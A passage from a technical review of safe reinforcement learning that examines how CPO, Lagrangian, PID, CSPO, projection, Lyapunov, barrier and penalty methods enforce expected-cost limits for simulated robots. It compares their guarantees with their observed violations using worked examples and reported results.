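This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because ε usually falls as the new policy gets closer to the old one. If ε fell in proportion to step length, a divergence of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ would be small enough, and the steps would be only 75 times shorter. But the divergence is an average over visited states, so the policy can still change a lot in a state it rarely visits. An algorithm also can't measure ε from a batch of data, since the worst state may be one the robot has never entered.

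### From the theorem to the code

Even the looser guarantee of Proposition 2 assumes that the algorithm uses the true costs, advantages and divergences and solves the trust-region problem exactly. In practice, the code uses estimates of these quantities and solves the problem approximately.

The linear and quadratic approximations are the easiest departure from the theory to correct. Suppose a policy takes an unsafe action with probability 0.01, and an update raises the log-odds of that action by 1. The linear approximation predicts a new probability of 0.020, but the true value is 0.027. The quadratic approximation gives a divergence of 0.005, about half the true value. CPO's line search can catch these errors.

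Conjugate gradient errors are harder to correct because they can change the direction of the step, and the line search can only change its length. They also affect $s = b^T H^{-1} b$, which CPO uses to check whether one update can bring the policy back under the limit. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), which develops a version of CPO for average reward and cost, lists the conjugate gradient approximation and sampling error as reasons that updates can produce infeasible policies.

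The advantages are also estimates, based partly on the critic, the network that predicts future cost. If the robot has rarely driven near one kind of hazard, the critic may predict too little cost there, and the surrogate will then understate the danger of driving closer. The line search can't detect this error because it uses the same advantages. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) trained a related trust-region method and found that its performance depended closely on how accurately it estimated cost advantages and values.

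Sampling noise would remain even with a perfect critic. Suppose the cost limit is 25, a batch contains 30 episodes, and the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40. The standard error of the average is then 40/√30 ≈ 7.3, so a policy with a true average cost of 32 would appear to be under the limit in about one batch out of six. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take 1,600 episodes for a single update, or 16 percent of a 10-million-step training run. Rare disasters are even harder to detect. The policy that spends one episode in 40 entirely inside a hazard has a 47 percent chance of incurring no cost in 30 episodes.

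The noise matters so much because CPO brings the policy's cost right up to the limit. The most rewarding feasible policy usually has a cost equal to the limit, and Achiam and colleagues report that CPO tracked the limit almost exactly in the simpler environments. If each update targets the limit and its errors are as likely to be positive as negative, about half of the iterates will exceed it. The errors also tend to be on the unsafe side, because CPO chooses the update that looks best on the current batch, which favours changes whose cost the batch happens to understate. The line search then checks the update against the same batch.

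Milosevic and colleagues similarly explain why CPO oscillates around the limit and overshoots it. They blame noisy estimates of the cost advantage and a constraint that affects updates only when the policy is near the boundary. Until then, the constraint does not slow CPO's approach to the limit. They also say that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction with infinite data, which is a slight overstatement. Unlimited data would give the exact value of the surrogate, but the surrogate would still underestimate the cost at the fork.

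The paper uses cost shaping to compensate for these errors. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with and without it, and found that the extra margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and that CPO came close to meeting the limit even without it. This is good evidence for the tasks they tested, but it doesn't supply the missing guarantee, because no theorem relates the size of the margin to the size of the errors.

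### A guarantee that does not carry over

Proposition 2 covers one update at a time, and only when the trust-region problem has a solution. If the current policy is feasible, leaving it unchanged is always a solution. But a neural network with random initial weights may start above the limit, and then the problem may have no solution. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) cites the Safety Gym results as showing that constrained algorithms fail to meet their limits, especially at the beginning of training.

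Starting from a feasible policy doesn't guarantee that later policies will be feasible either. The policy produced by the first update may exceed the limit by as much as the allowance, so the second update may start from an infeasible policy. If that second update has to be a recovery step, Proposition 2 doesn't apply to it. The cautious update avoids this problem because it takes each feasible policy to another feasible policy.

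Recovery starts only after the policy has broken the limit, and some variants take longer to get back within it. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* adds the reward gradient to its recovery step so that the policy loses less reward while recovering. This leaves less of the allowed policy change for reducing cost.

### What the limit leaves out

Even if every calculation were exact, two more gaps would remain. The first is that the theorem limits discounted cost, which gives later hazards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a robot could avoid hazards for the first 500 steps of each 1,000-step episode and spend the rest inside them. Its discounted cost would be about 0.65, well under the limit of 2.5, but its 500 steps in hazards would be 20 times the intended 25.

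*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, points out that a limit on expected cost also doesn't guarantee safety in any individual episode.

### Is CPO safe during training?

Researchers disagree in print about whether CPO keeps an agent safe while it learns. Much of the disagreement exists because they use "safe" and "guarantee" in different ways.

Achiam and colleagues describe CPO's guarantee in two ways. In their abstract, they claim guarantees for "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which is a fair summary of Proposition 2 if "near" isn't taken to mean that the violation is small. When they compare CPO with earlier methods, they write that it "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". This is true of the cautious update, given a feasible start and exact quantities, but not of the algorithm they ran, which they present as an approximation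 to that update.

*Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, by Chow, Nachum and colleagues, lists CPO among the algorithms that solve large CMDPs "while remaining safe during training", unlike Lagrangian methods, which aim only for a safe final policy. According to a footnote, "safe" refers to the CMDP's limit on expected cost, not the hard constraints of control theory.

They also show that CPO without its line search is a special case of one of their own algorithms. They claim that their algorithms are safe throughout training only if there is no function approximation error, so the same condition should apply to CPO. With that condition, their description is a reasonable account of what CPO is designed to do.

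Researchers who work on shields usually define safety more strictly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) defines it as staying in safe states at every step from every permitted starting state, and states that constrained approaches "typically do not guarantee safety". Even an ideal CPO would not guarantee safety in this sense, because a limit of 25 permits some hazard steps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) likewise puts methods that add a cost function in a separate category from shields, and attributes formal safety guarantees to shields.

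Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) raise a stronger objection in *ProSh*, because they too set a limit on expected cost. They accept that CPO and similar methods have local safety bounds, but write that they give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. This is right if a safe update means one that stays within the limit. Proposition 2 is a formal guarantee, but it permits a violation at every update. The permitted violation doesn't automatically shrink as training goes on, because δ stays fixed.

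*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes when a method is meant to provide safety from how strong its guarantee is. It classifies CPO as a method designed for safety during training, but with a guarantee that is probabilistic or in expectation. The paper's own method has to keep every intermediate policy safe under worst-case dynamics. The paper judges CPO by the same standard and reports violations in eight of its ten benchmarks. CPO therefore tries to control cost from the first update, but it can't guarantee that any particular policy or episode will be safe.

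A shield can still depend on estimates. ProSh's bound on expected cost during training depends on the accuracy of a learned cost critic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports that its shield allowed temporary violations early in training, while the shield's learned model of how the system moves was still poorly calibrated.

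## How do Lagrangian methods enforce a limit, and why do they overshoot it?

Lagrangian methods, like CPO, weight cost by a multiplier, but they adjust a stored multiplier after each batch, whereas CPO calculates a new one. This is simple enough to add to almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the multiplier often lags behind the value the current policy requires. Achiam writes in his thesis that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and led him to work on improving this older approach instead.

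### Two alternating updates

The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the method tries to solve

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right)$$

If a policy is over the limit, raising λ lowers this expression without bound, so no such policy can be the maximum. For a policy within the limit, the smallest value of the expression is the reward alone, reached at λ = 0, or at any λ if the cost equals the limit. The maximum is therefore the feasible policy with the highest reward.

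No algorithm can try every λ for every policy, so in practice two updates alternate:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \left[ J_R(\pi_{\theta_k}) - \lambda_k J_C(\pi_{\theta_k}) \right]$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0, \; \lambda_k + \eta \left( J_C(\pi_{\theta_k}) - d \right)\right)$$

The policy update is ordinary policy search on the penalised reward $r - \lambda_k c$. In the multiplier update, η sets how far λ moves for each unit of excess cost or slack. Researchers call such methods primal-dual because, in optimisation theory, the policy parameters are primal variables and the multiplier is a dual variable.

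TRPO-Lagrangian uses TRPO for the policy update. PPO-Lagrangian uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is simpler because it does not need the Fisher matrix or conjugate gradients. PPO limits policy changes by clipping. Once the probability of an action has changed by more than a set proportion, commonly 20 percent, moving it further in the favoured direction does not increase PPO's objective.

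A large multiplier λ can make the policy steps too large. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore divides the penalised objective by 1 + λ. With λ = 5, reward has a weight of 1/6 and cost a weight of 5/6.

### What the convergence proofs promise

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) proves that, under certain conditions, a Lagrangian method called RCPO converges with probability 1 to a policy that meets the limit. RCPO trains a critic on the penalised reward. It updates the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so that the policy has almost finished adapting to one value of the multiplier before that value changes. The proof requires these different speeds, and it also requires the step sizes to shrink towards zero in a particular way.

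The proof also assumes that every local minimum of the expected cost is a feasible policy, which means that reducing cost for long enough always brings the policy within the limit. If this assumption fails, RCPO may settle on a policy that is over the limit. Even when it holds, the theorem guarantees a feasible policy but not the most rewarding one.

The guarantee applies only in the limit of infinite training and doesn't bound how many earlier policies will be unsafe. The proof requires the multiplier to change slowly, but Stooke and colleagues point out that this may allow many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

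Tessler and colleagues' experiments on six simulated robots also departed from the theorem's assumptions. They scaled the multiplier's learning rate by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each reduction, so a million reductions would lower it by only 0.1 percent. RCPO had to keep average motor torque below 25 percent, and its final averages ranged from 15.2 to 26.7 percent. Three of the six were slightly over the limit, and Tessler and colleagues describe these results as "near feasible".

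### The damage done while the multiplier catches up

Suppose the Safety Gym robot has a cost of 75 per episode against a limit of 25. Its multiplier starts at 0 and rises by 0.02 per unit of excess cost, and the robot won't start avoiding hazards until the multiplier passes 5. Each iteration adds 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the multiplier takes five iterations to reach 5. Over those five iterations, at 30 episodes each, the robot spends 150 × 75 = 11,250 steps in hazards, three times the 3,750 that the limit allows.

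Starting with a higher multiplier shortens the delay but can make the policy overly cautious. When *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested several starting values for PPO-Lagrangian, high values often had this effect, and low ones could lead to prolonged violations or oscillating costs.

### Why the cost oscillates

The multiplier keeps rising past 5 as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. As a simple model, suppose each policy update lowers the cost by 10 for every unit the multiplier is above 5 and raises it by 10 for every unit below 5, with the cost kept between 0 and 75.

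By the time the cost falls to 25, the multiplier has reached 7.2. With a multiplier that high, the policy keeps becoming more cautious until it avoids hazards entirely, giving up reward that the limit would have allowed. The multiplier then takes several iterations to fall back to 5, and it keeps falling until the cost is above the limit again. From then on, the cost swings between about 0 and 50 every 14 iterations. The average is close to 25, but half of the policies are over the limit.

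Treating training as continuous shows where the swing comes from. If the cost changes at a rate of −10(λ − 5), and λ changes at a rate of η(*J* − *d*), then

$$\ddot{J} = -10\,\eta \,(J - d)$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with no friction. Its solution has a period of 2π/√0.2 ≈ 14 iterations, and the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost. Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle (90-degree) delay when they trained a four-legged robot in Safety Gym. Control engineers call this kind of multiplier update integral control because it responds to the accumulated error, and the delay is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

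Real training usually has some damping, but not always enough. Stooke and colleagues observed oscillations, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most Safety Gym environments. Raising η made the swings smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but eventually reduced the reward too. When η was very high, the multiplier jumped between extremes from one iteration to the next, and the policy had little chance to learn the task.

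### PID Lagrangian methods

Stooke and colleagues addressed this by borrowing the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering. At each iteration, their method calculates the excess $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ and a running total $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$, and sets

$$\lambda_k = \max\left(0, \; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max\left(0, \, J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1})\right)\right)$$

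The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of the three terms. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method. The integral term is still necessary because, when the cost stays at the limit, the other two terms are zero and only the integral term can keep the multiplier above zero.

The proportional term responds to the current excess and shrinks as soon as the excess does. In the spring equation, it adds friction:

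$$\ddot{J} = -10\,K_P\,\dot{J} - 10\,K_I\,(J - d)$$

The table shows both methods applied to the same simple model. Both use $K_I = 0.02$, and the proportional version also uses $K_P = 0.05$. The table lists each multiplier after that iteration's update.

| Iteration | Cost, integral only | Multiplier | Cost, with proportional term | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 1.0 | 75 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 75 | 5.0 | 59 | 6.2 |
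| 7 | 65 | 6.8 | 36 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 25 | 7.2 | 24 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 0 | 5.8 | 22 | 4.9 |
| 17 | 19 | 3.9 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 21 | 50 | 5.2 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 24 | 31 | 6.1 | 25 | 5.0 |

The integral-only method accumulates a cost regret of 362 by iteration 8, then more than 110 in every later cycle. Adding the proportional term reduces the initial regret to about 263 and almost eliminates the regret in later cycles. The cost is still 75 for the first three iterations, so the proportional term doesn't prevent the early violations.

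The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the policy violates the limit. Suppose the cost rises from 5 to 15 in one iteration, the running total is still zero, $K_P$ is 0.05 and $K_D$ is 0.1. The proportional term contributes −0.5 and the derivative term +1, so the multiplier becomes 0.5 while the cost is still 10 below the limit. An ordinary multiplier would stay at zero. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows a recovery.

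Stooke and colleagues tested the method on top of PPO. They compared a wide range of integral gains in four environments. Adding proportional control lowered cost regret in all four, except at the highest gains, where fast integral control dominated. In a task with the four-legged robot, proportional control achieved combinations of high reward and low regret that the ordinary method didn't reach at any gain. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in another task with the same robot.

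Later comparisons are less favourable to PID Lagrangian. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduces a method for limiting the cost of individual episodes, reports no significant difference in performance between PID Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on several tasks, even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, PID Lagrangian had a lower mean cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64).

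One possible reason is that the gains don't transfer well between tasks, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. Their alternative continuously estimates whatever is disturbing the cost, such as a change in the policy, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. It also starts with a target near the current cost and tightens it smoothly to the real limit. In the best cases they report, violations were 74 percent less frequent and 89 percent smaller. By design, the gradual target still permits some violations early in training.

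### CSPO and the slope of the cost

A PID controller uses only the measured cost, which shows how far the policy is over the limit but not how much the policy has to change to get back under it. Belouadah and colleagues designed Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) to use both pieces of information.

Let *g* be the excess cost and ∇*g* its gradient with respect to the policy parameters. If the cost were linear, the shortest step back to the limit would have length $g / \|\nabla g\|$. An excess of 10 is therefore one unit away when the gradient has length 10, but five units away when it has length 2. Trying to cover the whole distance at once would be risky with noisy estimates, so CSPO aims for a fraction *f* of it. It does this by adding a penalty to the usual Lagrangian objective:

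$$\frac{f}{2}\, w \, \max(0, g)^2, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\|\nabla g\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Taking the gradient of the whole objective shows that the penalty acts as an addition to the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + f \, w \, \max(0, g)$$

With *f* = 0.3 and an excess of 10, the effective multiplier rises by 0.03 where the gradient has length 10 and by 0.75 where it has length 2. Multiplying by the gradient length gives corrections of 0.3 and 1.5, both 30 percent of the distance to the limit. The optimiser scales this correction by its learning rate and combines it with the reward gradient, so one update won't normally cover the full 30 percent.

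The stored multiplier λ still follows the ordinary update. The extra term responds to a violation at once and disappears when the policy is feasible, so it doesn't change the solutions of the original constrained problem. But it can't act before the policy breaks the limit. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small enough CSPO update reduces the excess when it is above a threshold roughly proportional to 1/*f*. Below that threshold, the reward may still outweigh the constraint in the update.

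They measured recovery in three ways. Time to safety is the number of training epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit. Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it. Violation frequency is the fraction of epochs over the limit after the first 30 percent of training, so it misses many of the violations that occur while a multiplier that starts near zero is still rising.

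The experiments covered nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds each. Each run lasted 500 epochs of 20,000 steps. The table gives the average time to safety in epochs, with the number of violations in parentheses. APPO is another Lagrangian method that adds a quadratic penalty, but it doesn't scale the penalty by the gradient.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | APPO |
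|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 (66) | 7.1 (112) | 6.5 (144) | 4.1 (116) |
| PointButton | 3.7 (104) | 5.1 (83) | 5.0 (125) | 5.2 (145) |
| CarGoal | 4.2 (117) | 7.2 (141) | 6.1 (148) | 4.4 (135) |
| CarButton | 4.5 (116) | 11.8 (214) | 12.3 (108) | 5.0 (142) |
| Ant | 5.2 (123) | 14.0 (122) | 8.9 (135) | 4.6 (139) |
| Humanoid | 4.9 (101) | 9.7 (140) | 6.5 (124) | 4.2 (135) |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 (40) | 26.3 (110) | 9.3 (118) | 3.2 (84) |
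| Hopper | 2.3 (13) | 20.7 (83) | 9.5 (114) | 3.0 (129) |
| Swimmer | 4.4 (20) | 8.7 (28) | 12.8 (116) | 5.2 (25) |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian and PID Lagrangian on every task. In PointGoal, where a simple robot drives to a series of goals, a violation lasted about 62 episodes with CSPO and 142 with PPO-Lagrangian. APPO recovered about as quickly as CSPO on average across the nine tasks, so most of the speedup probably comes from the immediate penalty rather than the gradient scaling. But CSPO had fewer violations than APPO on all nine tasks, which is better evidence that the scaling helps.

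CSPO's average reward preservation was between 0.96 and 1.01 on eight tasks and 0.91 on Swimmer, where the standard deviation was 0.99. Recovery took longer where the cost changed steeply with the policy, as Belouadah and colleagues intended, because CSPO makes smaller corrections there. On Humanoid, recovery took 2.3 epochs in the flattest regions and 6.2 in the steepest.

Over the last 100 epochs, CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian's exceeded it on four. CSPO also earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in PointGoal, 23.8 against 21.8. On HalfCheetah, however, it returned 2,008, well below PID Lagrangian's 2,798, and PID Lagrangian also met the limit. Belouadah and colleagues used *f* = 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, so they tuned CSPO somewhat for each type of task. They also warn that CSPO's gradient estimates may be unreliable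 when costs are rare or change abruptly.

CSPO's correction switches off when the policy is within the limit, but the stored multiplier can still fall there, which can let the policy exceed the limit again in pursuit of reward. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses this with a second multiplier that doesn't fall when the policy becomes safe. During training, it tries small random changes to the policy's actions, uses a cost critic to look for safer ones, and trains the policy towards them. The second multiplier rises whenever this search finds a safer action and otherwise stays the same.

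In tests on PointGoal after training, one version of this method had an average cost of 12.6 and a reward of 25.6. The corresponding Lagrangian method had a cost of 21.3 and a reward of 20.6, and the PID version had a cost of 26.5 and a reward of 26.2. Part of the improvement in safety comes from staying well below the limit of 25, which can reduce reward. On a similar task with a car, the method of Liu and colleagues had a cost of 13.0 and a reward of 31.8, while the ordinary Lagrangian method had a cost of 25.9 and a reward of 34.8.

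### When only the average converges

Oscillation can continue forever even with exact calculations. Suppose the robot has a cost limit of 0.5 and chooses between a shortcut with reward 1 and cost 1 and a detour with reward 0 and cost 0. If the multiplier is 0.98, the best policy always takes the shortcut. With a step size of η = 0.1, the excess of 0.5 raises the multiplier to 1.03, and the best policy now always takes the detour. The slack of 0.5 then lowers the multiplier back to 0.98, and the cycle repeats.

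The optimal policy, which tosses a coin to choose between the two routes, appears only as the average of the iterates. Many convergence theorems for primal-dual methods concern this kind of average, called a mixture policy. They show that after enough iterations, a policy drawn at random from all those produced so far has nearly optimal expected reward and at most a small expected constraint violation.

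Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain why the mixture is unsatisfactory in practice. Using it means storing every policy from training and drawing one at random each time. The limit holds only on average over the draws, so an individual policy may far exceed it. In the example, an operator who draws one policy and keeps it has a 50% chance of getting a robot that always takes the shortcut, at twice the permitted cost.

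A common remedy is to give the policy a small bonus for randomness. The bonus is a weight τ times the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. For the robot, the best probability of taking the shortcut becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 1)/\tau}}$$

With τ = 0.1, this probability is 0.62 at a multiplier of 0.95 and 0.38 at 1.05. The policy changes gradually with the multiplier instead of jumping from one extreme to the other, and at λ = 1 it is the coin toss. The policy and the multiplier can therefore converge together. In general, the bonus also shifts the solution slightly away from the true optimum. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) describes the trade-off between a small error and fast convergence.

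*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) offers another remedy, an "optimistic" update that uses a prediction of the next gradient as well as the current one. The policy and multiplier then approach a solution at a linear rate: the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each update. Lu and colleagues caution that this rate depends on constants that may be arbitrarily large. The linear rate also requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state.

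Lu and colleagues avoid that requirement by using the entropy bonus and shrinking the multiplier slightly at every step. On a problem with a single choice between two actions, their method converged while a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating. If their method starts from a good policy, the number of policy-gradient calculations it needs to bring the final policy within an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as many calculations, compared with about 1,000 times as many under the 1/ε^10 rate that Lu and colleagues give for *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*.

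Their theorems cover policies stored as tables and policies that score actions using weighted sums of fixed features. They don't show that a neural network trained with PPO-Lagrangian will stop oscillating. Like the theorem for RCPO, they don't bound how far earlier policies may exceed the limit.

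## Do projections, penalties and barriers keep the policy within the limit?

Some of these methods keep the policy within the limit in theory, but none can guarantee it in practice, because each has to estimate a new policy's cost from data that an older policy collected. All of them are designed to avoid the delay caused by a slowly changing Lagrange multiplier. Projection methods improve the reward and then move the policy back to the limit. Penalty and switching methods change the objective as the cost nears or crosses the limit. C-TRPO, a newer method, keeps the objective unchanged and reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies.

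### Reward first, then projection

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split CPO's update in two. Their method, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step, which ignores cost. If the predicted cost is then over the limit, PCPO moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised constraint. In the notation of the CPO update, where *e* is the current excess, the two steps add up to

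$$x = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q}}\, H^{-1} g \;-\; \max\left(0, \; \frac{e + \sqrt{2\delta/q}\; r}{s}\right) H^{-1} b$$

The first term is the TRPO step. The numerator of the fraction is how far the policy is predicted to exceed the limit after that step, and the second term removes this excess. This version uses the KL divergence to decide which policy is nearest, but the paper also tests ordinary distance between parameters.

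The two-parameter example shows what the split changes. As before, the trust region is a circle of radius 0.2.

| Cost before the update | CPO, change in reward | PCPO step | PCPO, change in reward | Length of PCPO step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 under the limit | +0.283 | (0.141, 0.141) | +0.283 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 under the limit | +0.244 | (0.05, 0.141) | +0.191 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 over the limit | +0.073 | (−0.1, 0.141) | +0.041 | 0.17 |
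| 0.3 over the limit | −0.2 | (−0.3, 0.141) | −0.159 | 0.33 |

In the middle two rows, PCPO gains less than CPO because the projection shortens the step and leaves part of the trust region unused. The CSPO paper notes more generally that separating the steps simplifies the update, but PCPO accounts for feasibility only after the step to increase reward.

In the last row, CPO would need a recovery step and would still be 0.1 over the limit afterwards. PCPO returns to the limit in one update, according to the surrogate, but its step goes well outside the trust region, where the surrogate is less reliable. When PCPO starts from a feasible policy, its theorem gives the same bound as CPO's, with the same allowance of about 1,400ε at γ = 0.99. The guarantee is weaker when it starts from an infeasible policy, because $\delta + e^2/2s$ replaces δ in the allowance. In the example, this raises the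 value from 0.02 to 0.065 and makes the allowance 1.8 times as large.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two of CPO's robot tasks and two traffic-management tasks. On average, they report 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15 percent more reward than earlier methods.

### First-order versions

PCPO still needs the Fisher matrix and conjugate gradients. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Optimization in Policy Space for Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both by reversing the order. Their method, FOCOPS, first works out the ideal next policy without asking whether a neural network can represent it, and then trains the network to imitate that policy. The ideal policy is

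$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s) \, \exp\left(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \nu A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose a robot chooses between driving fast and driving slowly with equal probability. Driving fast has a reward advantage and a cost advantage of 0.5 each, and driving slowly has −0.5 for both. With λ = 1 and no weight on cost (ν = 0), the ideal policy drives fast with probability 0.73. Raising ν to 2 lowers that probability to 0.27.

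If λ and ν are exactly right, π* satisfies CPO's bound. But finding those values requires summing or integrating over all actions in each state, so Zhang and colleagues choose a fixed λ by trial and error and adjust ν after each batch according to the measured excess over the limit. The adjustment to ν is the ordinary Lagrangian update and has the same delay. In the abstract, they claim "a guarantee for constraint satisfaction throughout training", but the theorem covers only π*, and the policy that acts in the environment is a network that approximates π*.

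On six simulated robots with a speed limit, FOCOPS ended training with its average cost within the limit for all six. It earned more reward than CPO and two Lagrangian methods on five of them.

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduced CUP, which takes PCPO's steps in the same order but uses first-order optimisers. Its theory extends CPO's bound to generalised advantage estimation, the usual way of blending observed totals with a critic's predictions. However, one form of the new error term grows with the number of states unless the estimate relies on the critic after a single step, so that form gives no useful bound for a robot with continuous sensor readings.

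Milosevic and colleagues measured cost regret over whole training runs on eight tasks. FOCOPS had more regret than CPO on seven of them, and CUP had more on all eight. The researchers class both, along with TRPO-Lagrangian, as methods that use Lagrangian-style optimisation in practice and tend to earn high rewards but have high regret.

### A separate limit in every state

The Lyapunov-based methods of Chow and colleagues deal with the surrogate's main weakness, which is that it averages over states the old policy visited. In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity that cannot increase as a system runs, and engineers use one to prove that the system stays within bounds. Chow and colleagues build theirs from the expected future cost of a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that is already feasible. In its simplest form, the resulting constraint applies to every state *s*:

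$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_B}(s,a)\right] \le (1-\gamma)\left(d - J_C(\pi_B)\right)$$

This works because of the performance difference identity, which gives the new policy's extra cost as an average of these advantages over the states it visits, divided by 1 − γ. If the advantage is at most the right-hand side in every state, so is the average, whichever states the new policy visits. The extra cost is therefore at most $d - J_C(\pi_B)$, so the new policy is feasible.

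Suppose the robot at the fork has a cost limit of 0.03 and its current policy has a cost of 0.01. CPO's surrogate would allow the update described earlier, which raises the probabilities of turning right and of crossing quickly from 0.1 to 0.2, although the new policy's true cost is 0.04. The Lyapunov approach divides the slack of 0.02 between the two decisions. The robot may still turn right with probability 0.2, but it may cross quickly with probability only 0.11, so the true cost is 0.022.

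The robot stays within its limit but is cautious, leaving 0.008 of it unused. If the baseline is exactly at the limit, the new policy cannot add cost in any state, even if it saves more in other states.

The method must also start from a feasible policy, and its guarantee requires exact cost values in every state. A robot with continuous sensors has to estimate these values with a network and can check the constraint only at states it has sampled. Each new policy becomes the next baseline, so an error in one update can weaken the next.

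### Where a penalised policy settles

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, use a barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) adds a logarithm to PPO's objective:

$$\frac{1}{t} \log\left(d - J_C(\pi)\right)$$

The parameter *t* sets how sharp the barrier is. In the gradient, the barrier acts like a multiplier of $1/(t(d - J_C))$, which rises automatically as the slack $d - J_C$ shrinks.

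Suppose each extra hazard step per episode earns the Safety Gym robot 0.1 units of reward, and the limit is 25 steps. With *t* = 2, the barrier's penalty for one more step reaches 0.1 when the policy is 5 steps below the limit, so the policy settles at 20 steps and gives up 0.5 units of reward. The barrier therefore introduces a bias, because the policy that maximises the new objective is not the best policy within the limit. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most *m*/*t* with *m* limits, which is also 0.5 here. However, their proof treats a point where the gradient is zero as the optimum, which need not be true for a neural network.

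A larger *t* reduces the bias but also the safety margin. With *t* = 20, the robot's cost settles at 24.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5. That offers almost no protection from noise, since the average cost in the earlier example with 30 episodes per batch had a standard error of 7.3. If the estimated cost goes over 25, the logarithm is undefined. IPO therefore needs a feasible starting policy and some other way to recover if it leaves the feasible set. Some log-barrier methods have proofs of zero violations, but these assume the learner is given more information in advance.

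The bias can be harmless or even useful. In one experiment, a robot gathered apples among bombs and was allowed to hit an average of one bomb per episode. A randomly initialised policy hit about 0.8. With CPO, this rose to about 1, while with IPO it fell to about 0.25. Both earned almost as much reward as methods with no limit. IPO kept reducing the number of bombs hit because the barrier always slightly favours policies that are further below the limit.

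A smooth penalty that applies only above the limit has the opposite bias. It lets the policy exceed the limit because it is too weak near the limit to hold the policy there. If the robot's penalty is 0.01 times the square of the excess, the policy settles at a cost of 30, where one more hazard step adds as much to the penalty as to the reward.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both biases with a penalty that has a sharp corner at the limit. Their method, P3O, subtracts

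$$\kappa \, \max\left(0, \; \text{predicted excess cost}\right)$$

from the reward objective, with a fixed coefficient κ. For the robot, any κ above 0.1 makes 25 the best place to stop, because each further hazard step costs more than it earns and each step below 25 gives up reward for nothing. In general, Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalised update has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier.

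That multiplier is unknown and changes between updates. In the two-parameter example, it is 0.742 when the policy is 0.05 under the limit and 1.577 when it is 0.1 over. With κ = 1, P3O's penalty would be strong enough in the first case, but in the second the best step would be (0, 0.2), which doesn't reduce the excess. A very large κ creates another problem. The theorem assumes that the algorithm knows which states the new policy will visit, and the error from using the old policy's states instead can grow in proportion to κ. Zhang and colleagues rescale the advantages to a standard range and report that one fixed κ then works well across tasks.

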